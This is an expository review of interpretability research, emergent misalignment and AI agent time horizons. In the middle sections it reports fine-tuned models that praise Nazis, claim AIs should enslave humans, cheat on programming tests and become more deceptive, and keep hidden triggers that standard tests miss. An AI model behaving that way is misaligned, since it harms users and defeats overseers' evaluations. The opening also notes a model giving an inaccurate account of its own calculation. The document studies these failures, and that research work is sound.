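The model's explanation of its calculation was wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same features as before. The model learned how people explain addition from training on human text, and separately learned to do addition.

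Addition is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when a feature is active. When they labelled features from ordinary text alone, they made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so labels for features that represent such requests are much less certain.

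There may also be more than one correct way to divide up the calculation. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly as waves, as networks trained on modular addition do. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are essentially rough and precise versions of this same method, although some, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit the wave description. They do not claim that their features are the simplest set of parts.

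### One lookup, many uses

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. They also found it in academic citations, such as those to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995.

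When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model dated the citation to 1998. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the feature's activity alone, because it shows that the same component does the same job in a sentence that never mentions addition. As in the experiments on combining skills, the model needs more than the component. It must also recognise that a citation calls for addition and identify which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this.

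The model can also use a result as an intermediate step. In the code "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features respond to the kind of expression and direct the 9 into the multiplication instead, and the model outputs 27.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs are satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts, and the failures follow a pattern. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" that marks a correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

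Unusual text causes a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

The features depend on the tool used to find them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. So a count of the parts, or of how often the model reuses them, partly depends on the size of the transcoder. Such a count can miss reuse, because two features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism.

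The copy also becomes less faithful over successive layers. When researchers make the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects are fairly similar one layer later but diverge more over further layers. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds earlier layers at the values the researchers chose. Changes in the model's final answer, such as 98 instead of 95, are therefore the most convincing tests.

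Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding. They write that even for simple prompts, a faithful description seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Krakauer and colleagues quote this remark to argue that language models lack emergent intelligence. To them, it suggests a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way, rather than a mind that does more with less.

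A very large graph can still be understandable. The full wiring diagram of a computer is also enormous, but engineers understand it because the same few components recur. Whether researchers can understand a model's graph depends on how far they can simplify it before it stops predicting anything. The shared lookup feature is a small example of a model reusing one component, although it is only one of 30 million features.

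### The case for starting from the top

A stronger criticism is that the programme starts at the wrong level. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts and properties that no small group of parts has. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. On this view, AI researchers should also start with large-scale patterns.

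The argument also rests on size. An advanced model takes up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

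Hendrycks and Hiscott then cite earlier setbacks in interpretability research. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, barely changed when researchers replaced some of its layers with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but it vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the transcoder, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

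This record is a good reason to distrust a neat explanation of a component until someone has tested it on new data. It is weaker support for the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The essay appeared two months after the Anthropic studies but does not discuss them, and the swapped lookup feature passed the kind of test that the BERT neuron failed.

The argument from size works against a complete explanation of a model, but researchers seldom need one. The account of 36 + 59 fits into a paragraph because it covers a single kind of problem. The warning about lost detail does apply to it, and Ameisen and colleagues measured the cost of simplification on another prompt. Completeness here is the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph explains:

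| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the largest of these graphs leaves some of the input unexplained, and a graph small enough to read at a glance leaves about two fifths of it unexplained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that single components offer far less insight than the organisation between them. But redundancy makes it harder to learn what a part does by removing it, and does not show that the part does nothing. An aircraft can fly with one engine switched off, even though that engine normally provides thrust.

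Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behaviour. Such a pattern is a feature in the sense used here, because it can be identified and changing it has a predicted effect. The dispute is therefore more about which size of part is useful, and whether tracing how the parts interact is worthwhile, than about whether models have parts.

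A top-down science of language models needs coarse-grained variables like the pressure and temperature that let meteorologists ignore molecules. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described one candidate, a shared workspace of representations that a model can put into words. To qualify by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the workspace would have to screen off the rest of the network, meaning that two runs with the same workspace contents should continue in the same way, whatever else differed between them. Patching could test this. In the addition example, the model described carrying the 1 rather than the paths it had used, which suggests that some of the computation would remain outside the workspace.

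Lindsey and colleagues defend working from the bottom up because researchers can't test a hypothesis they haven't thought of. They expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise rhyming verse, choosing each rhyme only at the end of the line. But after a first line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there could make the model write a different line ending in "habit". They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, but a search that started from the improvisation hypothesis could have missed it.

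They do not claim that the method can certify a model as safe. They say that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more pragmatic programme, in which researchers start from a concrete problem and judge methods by whether they help solve it. Nanda and his colleagues accept much of the criticism of the field's record but still support looking inside models.

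### Modules without specialised neurons

Critics and defenders both accept that single neurons are often uninformative, but a network may still have modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) looks for modules in subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity.

Suppose a network uses the number a for one task and b for another, and stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in a second. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. A later layer recovers a by averaging the two values and b by halving their difference. Setting the first neuron to 0 gives a = 1 and b = −1, which disrupts both tasks. Removing a from both neurons leaves 1 and −1, which gives a = 0 and b = 1, so only the first task is disrupted. The network is modular, but each module is spread across both neurons. Paul Smolensky's scheme for storing "John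 loves Mary" has the same property.

Saha and colleagues use a test from the study of brain injuries. In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. A single dissociation is less informative, because the impaired ability might just be the harder one.

Researchers trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on eleven tasks modelled on psychology experiments. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Earlier research had found specialised groups of neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

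Saha and colleagues searched for the parts that served each task, removed them, and scored how cleanly the two tasks came apart:

| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A score of zero means no double dissociation. In the tanh networks, even the best division of the neurons found by search scored only 0.08. The networks had modules that could not have been found by sorting neurons, although their score of 0.47 was far from complete separation.

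Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image networks, and for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The main evidence is indirect. They took an image, found its nearest neighbours in each subspace, and checked what these had in common with it. In one network, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style about 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. When they could only sort neurons into groups, the two rates were almost equal. This shows that the network stores the two kinds of information separately. It is less clear whether the network also uses them separately. Saha and colleagues identify the experiment still needed, which is to remove the content subspace and see whether the network can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

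The method works only for functions that researchers specify in advance, because they must supply pairs of examples that differ in one respect and match in the other. They can use it to confirm that two suspected modules are separate, but they would not have discovered the lookup feature for 6 and 9 this way.

### Training for separable parts

Modules may also become easier to find if training encourages them. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of inputs. They added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero but did not explicitly require the networks to form modules.

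After training, they silenced each weight in turn to see which of the five outputs it affected. For each task, they kept the weights with the largest effects and silenced the others. Each extract mostly preserved performance on its own task but did worse on the rest. The penalty made the extracts smaller and more specialised, mainly in the deepest layer, while earlier layers were still used for several tasks. A penalty that shrinks weights without pushing them to zero had a much weaker effect.

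The researchers then joined the extracts without further training. To compute a(a + b), they gave a and b to the addition part, converted its output into clean binary digits, and passed the result to the multiplication part together with a. A second arrangement computed a² + ab. With the stronger penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on the same task.

Few experiments show reuse so directly, but the result is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy is the share of binary digits that are right, and guessing can get about half of them right. The researchers also chose the order of the steps and cleaned up the intermediate results, much as a harness would. The experiment shows that the parts are reusable, but not that the network combines them in this way by itself.

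In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to transformers. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training and found that the circuits for simple tasks were smaller than in ordinary transformers. The result partly answers the argument from size, because it shows that a circuit's complexity depends on how developers train the network as well as on the task. The method does not shrink the graphs of existing models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

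Competition can also encourage modules to form. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of an image network into groups of neurons and let only the most active group respond to each image. Training rewarded a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups overall. Some groups came to specialise in categories such as dogs or vehicles, although the groups had no labels. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

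When all the groups stayed active during training, they still developed preferences for particular categories, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. A group that responds mainly to dogs may therefore be unable to recognise a dog without the others. Researchers can find out only by testing that group separately.

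## Narrow training that changes a model's general conduct

Developers who fine-tune a model on one task usually expect to change only its behaviour on that task. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which the model's behaviour changed far more broadly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several later ones.

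"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as expected. But its replies to harmless questions unrelated to code also sometimes included praise for Nazi ideology, illegal advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

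To measure this, the team asked eight selected questions many times and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

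In comparison experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the broad change either, and they differed from the insecure-code models, which usually still refused such requests. Since the insecure code was the same with and without the explicit request, the team suggested that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers.

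The comparison with requested code is less clear in smaller models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training on insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0%. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after training on unusual but harmless preferences, and cites 4.01% from another study that used misaligned code. Rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence that a model has picked up malicious intent, though this does not account for the much higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

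The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Nadaf notes that GPT-4o's rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

### Whether anyone foresaw it

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that Betley's team found the effect by accident. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team writes that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour, and that machine-learning researchers generally found it surprising. The team's statements don't measure how many experts would have guessed the result if asked, but an accidental discovery is good evidence that the people who chose the training data did not expect the result.

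The supplement also defends the word "emergent" against the objection of Krakauer and colleagues that machine-learning researchers use it too broadly. It follows Wei and colleagues' definition and notes that the effect is stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent from GPT-4o-mini. But Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it falls short of a jump in ability. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily after the first 40 or so training steps, so the effect did not arrive suddenly during training either. Removing weight decay, which makes grokking less likely, made no difference.

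The effect was weakly emergent, however. The training data and the model's parameters determined the outcome, but people learned of it only by training the model and asking it unrelated questions.

### Features for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for a component that could explain the spread. They first showed that the effect was not limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and training on any one field made the model broadly misaligned. RL that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example answer, so they suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

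To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after the bad fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's vector at every token:

```
steered activity  =  original activity  +  s × feature vector
```

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. The researchers limited s so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. Strengthening the ten features with the strongest effects produced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

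The researchers named the most effective feature "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others are active on sarcastic text, such as long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening these features makes bad advice more likely, so it lowers the loss during the narrow fine-tuning. But the same features affect answers on other subjects, so the model's conduct changes there too.

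If this is right, composition explains why the effect was so broad. A part that the model used only for code could have changed without affecting its advice on marriage, but a change to a widely reused part affects all the tasks that rely on it. Reuse can therefore make a system's behaviour more surprising to someone who does not know which tasks share parts.

The method is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, but it has some independent support. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were also among the 100 that became most active when the researchers looked only at the fine-tuning examples, not the test questions. The toxic persona feature also separated, without error, the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones.

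No single persona explains all of the misconduct. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual mistakes, while strengthening a satire feature did cause factual mistakes. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misconduct matched that of any one feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misconduct across eight open models and 13 training sets and found the same variety. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct could behave very differently, so the overall rate is a poor coarse-grained variable.

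### A shared direction that is not always shared

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reached a similar explanation in 2025 by a simpler method. They took the average activity of a misaligned model over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones, which gives a direction d. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. If d has length one, removing it from the activity x leaves:

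```
x  −  (x·d) d
```

Soligo and colleagues called the direction convergent because models trained on different data had nearly the same one. Most of the cosine similarities between the models' directions were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

Turner and colleagues also showed that a small change to a network can broadly change its conduct. They produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in the model. Such an adapter computes a single number from the matrix's input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the matrix's output.

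Li and colleagues tested the shared direction on a wider range of training data. They compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, and rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content. For example, a function might return the same wrong medical advice. The average similarities were:

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
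|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

They then tried to repair a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model by removing these directions. The model had been trained on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%. If the two models had shared one component for misalignment, the rate should have fallen both times.

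This is hard to reconcile with the toxic persona feature, which rose in GPT-4o after training on either code or advice. The difference in models may be enough to explain the conflict, but the methods also differ. An average difference includes everything that separates two sets of answers, so for a model trained on code it could include features of code that have little to do with malice. Whatever the reason, a direction found in one fine-tuned model can't be relied on to repair another.

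### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues think the persona explanation makes the effect seem stranger than it is. They argue that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training examples. They collected 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, recorded the original model's activity on each, and measured its distance from the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between this distance and misconduct after fine-tuning averaged −0.73, compared with about −0.07 for the original models.

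The reported correlation makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the correlation from the layer where it was highest. But similar correlations appeared in many layers, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

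Betley and colleagues had also found that asking for output in the form of Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. The general change in conduct is therefore uneven, and a test with questions unlike the training data will understate it.

To compare this with a persona, Li and colleagues instructed unmodified models to act evil. The correlation between distance and misconduct then averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for four fine-tuned models, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in a Gemma model and −0.66 in the Olmo model, almost the same as the −0.65 that fine-tuning gave in the Olmo model. The results count against a complete switch of character,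 but they are compatible with persona features that become more active on some prompts than on others.

### Finding the part before the training

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an introduction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected who seemed to be speaking. Nadaf used these differences to extract a set of four directions for each of four fields. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 expected for random sets.

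Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout the fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large set of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

Few experiments identify a part so independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, because Nadaf defined the part before the behaviour existed. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not separate the part that generalises the behaviour from the part needed to learn it. It is also not very surprising that directions for a reckless speaker make a model reckless. The evidence comes from one model, and repeating the experiment in a case where the model still learns the narrow behaviour after the removal would be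 much more informative.

### Prevention and reversal

The effect at first looked easy to undo. Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. When they mixed good and bad examples from the start, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health advice was wrong or about three quarters of the code was insecure.

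Two papers from 2026 suggest that such cures can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that a few good examples seemed to restore a model almost at once, but traced most of the apparent recovery to a difference in answer length. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper does not show that OpenAI's result had the same cause, but anyone repeating that experiment should check whether it did.

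*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, much as users asked for insecure code in the original comparison. All three remedies could make a model look normal on standard tests, but certain contexts still triggered misalignment as broad as an untreated model's. The triggers can be hard to guess, so a misalignment score of zero on a fixed list of questions may only mean that none of them contained a trigger.

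Editing the network after training has not worked well either. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the disposition from the parameters, and it survived all of them. In one case, nearly all of the structure re-formed in the directions that the edit had cleared.

### From explanation to forecast

Wang and colleagues point out that their search was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An explanation found this way might fit only the cases that inspired it, so it should be judged by whether it predicts something new.

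The toxic persona feature has passed a modest version of this test. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive. In both cases, a feature found through one kind of bad training served as an early warning in another situation, though only after the model had been trained.

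Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the outcome before training. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery or deception. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given set would significantly increase a given failure. They tested the forecasting system on training sets and models it had not seen, using the five most capable models. The answer was yes in about 22% of the test cases.

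Their system combined four numbers:

1. How often the failure had appeared in other training runs.
2. How consistently the data pushes towards that failure.
3. How strongly the data pushes towards any failure at all.
4. How often the model already showed the failure.

An AI system produced the second and third numbers by reading the training examples. The forecasts relied mainly on the third number, which came from the persona explanation. That explanation implies that consistent bad conduct of one kind should spread to other kinds.

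Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it did not, the system ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models that read some of the examples and made a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, so the result is still not obvious to a capable reader of the data. The system's probabilities were only moderately informative, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for answering "22%" every time.

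So an idea from the explanation has helped to predict new cases. But the system makes its forecast from the training data, without using the target model's features. The forecast supports the claim that consistent misconduct spreads, but it would work equally well if the toxic persona feature did not exist. The more specific claim, that one direction works in differently trained models, led to a prediction about Olmo that was wrong.

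The forecasts also concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their system to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

The test also included only failures that the researchers had thought of in advance. In early 2025, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether training a model on insecure code leads it to praise Nazis. Chen and colleagues propose withholding some kinds of failure while building the forecasting system, then checking whether it can still flag the training sets that cause them.

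## Predicting long tasks from single steps

A general change in a model's behaviour is hard to forecast because nobody knows in advance which parts of the model it will involve. A long task looks more predictable because it is a series of steps. If the task succeeds only when every step does, anyone who knows how often a model succeeds at one step can estimate its success rate on the whole task by multiplying the rates for each step, as they would to estimate how often it gets every digit of a sum right.

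Most tests of this idea use data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR hired skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many actions in a row, then attempted the same tasks several times each. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the same measure for tasks it completes in 80% of its attempts.

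A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task.

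### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest compositional prediction comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that every minute of human working time carries the same independent risk of a fatal error. If the agent gets through one minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability qᵗ. The 50% horizon, T50, fixes the value of q:

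```
S(t)      =  q^t
S(T50)    =  1/2,   so   q = 2^(−1/T50)
S(t)      =  2^(−t/T50)

0.8       =  2^(−T80/T50)
T80       =  T50 × log₂(1/0.8)  =  0.32 × T50
```

T50 is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The prediction is the same whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

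Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, even though it had one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

### Testing the 80% prediction

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon from a 50% horizon, so it is easy to compare with METR's figures:

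| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 32 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

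METR tested the first three models on its original suite of 170 tasks and the other two on an enlarged suite of 228. Every 80% horizon is shorter than predicted. Ord considered the small difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error, but the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 is less than a third of the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, although its 50% horizon was a record.

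These figures are much less precise than they look. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, and stresses that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. Both come from one logistic curve fitted to all the results:

```
success rate  =  1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
80% horizon   =  h × (1/4)^(1/β)
```

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A β of about 1.22 would give Ord's ratio of 0.32, so using a logistic curve does not by itself rule out his prediction. But the fit is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to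 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

METR also tried other curves and a rough correction for errors in the human times. With these changes, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is between 0.17 and 0.23 times its 50% horizon, about twice the original ratio of 0.10. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain. All of these ratios are still below 0.32, so the fitting method probably explains only part of the gap.

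The figures for Mythos Preview are the weakest, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Only 31 tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

The half-life model treats all tasks of the same length as equally risky. Suppose instead that 70% of tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and 30% are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. The risk per minute never changes within a task. The last column gives the success rate for a single half-life of 4 h 51 min, which has the same 50% horizon:

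| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 min | 97% | 41% | 80% | 94% |
| 1 h 33 min | 90% | 4% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 h 51 min | 71% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 h 42 min | 51% | 0% | 36% | 25% |

The 80% horizon is 26 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4 h 51 min, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard group lowers the average success rate on short tasks. On long tasks, nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy group, so the average falls more slowly than a single half-life predicts. The proportions are invented to fit, and others would fit too, but they show that mixed difficulty alone could produce the whole gap.

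METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs per task would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

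The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks which take two minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 lies near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length.

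### Linked errors and recovery

Errors can be linked in two ways, with opposite effects on the ratio. One is that they share a cause, such as a misread instruction. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes 35% of tasks if the errors are independent, but 90% if every error comes from a misreading that spoils all ten steps in one run out of ten. With a shared cause, the success rate falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts, which lowers the ratio, as mixed difficulty does.

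One error can also make the next more likely. An agent that writes a faulty function may build on it for the rest of the task. The risk then rises as the task goes on, so the agent does better than predicted on short tasks and worse on long ones, which raises the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon. If the risk per minute grew in proportion to the time already worked, that ratio would be 0.57. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answer without reasoning first, while Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode was still relatively stable at the hundredth turn.

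Recovering from errors at a constant rate does not explain a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, because it lengthens both by the same factor. Suppose an agent makes a potentially fatal error in 1% of minutes and repairs 80% of these errors. The risk of failure falls to 0.2% per minute and the half-life rises from 69 minutes to 346, but the 80% horizon is still 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The ratio falls only if the agent gets better at avoiding or repairing errors during the task, perhaps because it has become familiar with the code. It rises if later errors are harder to repair.

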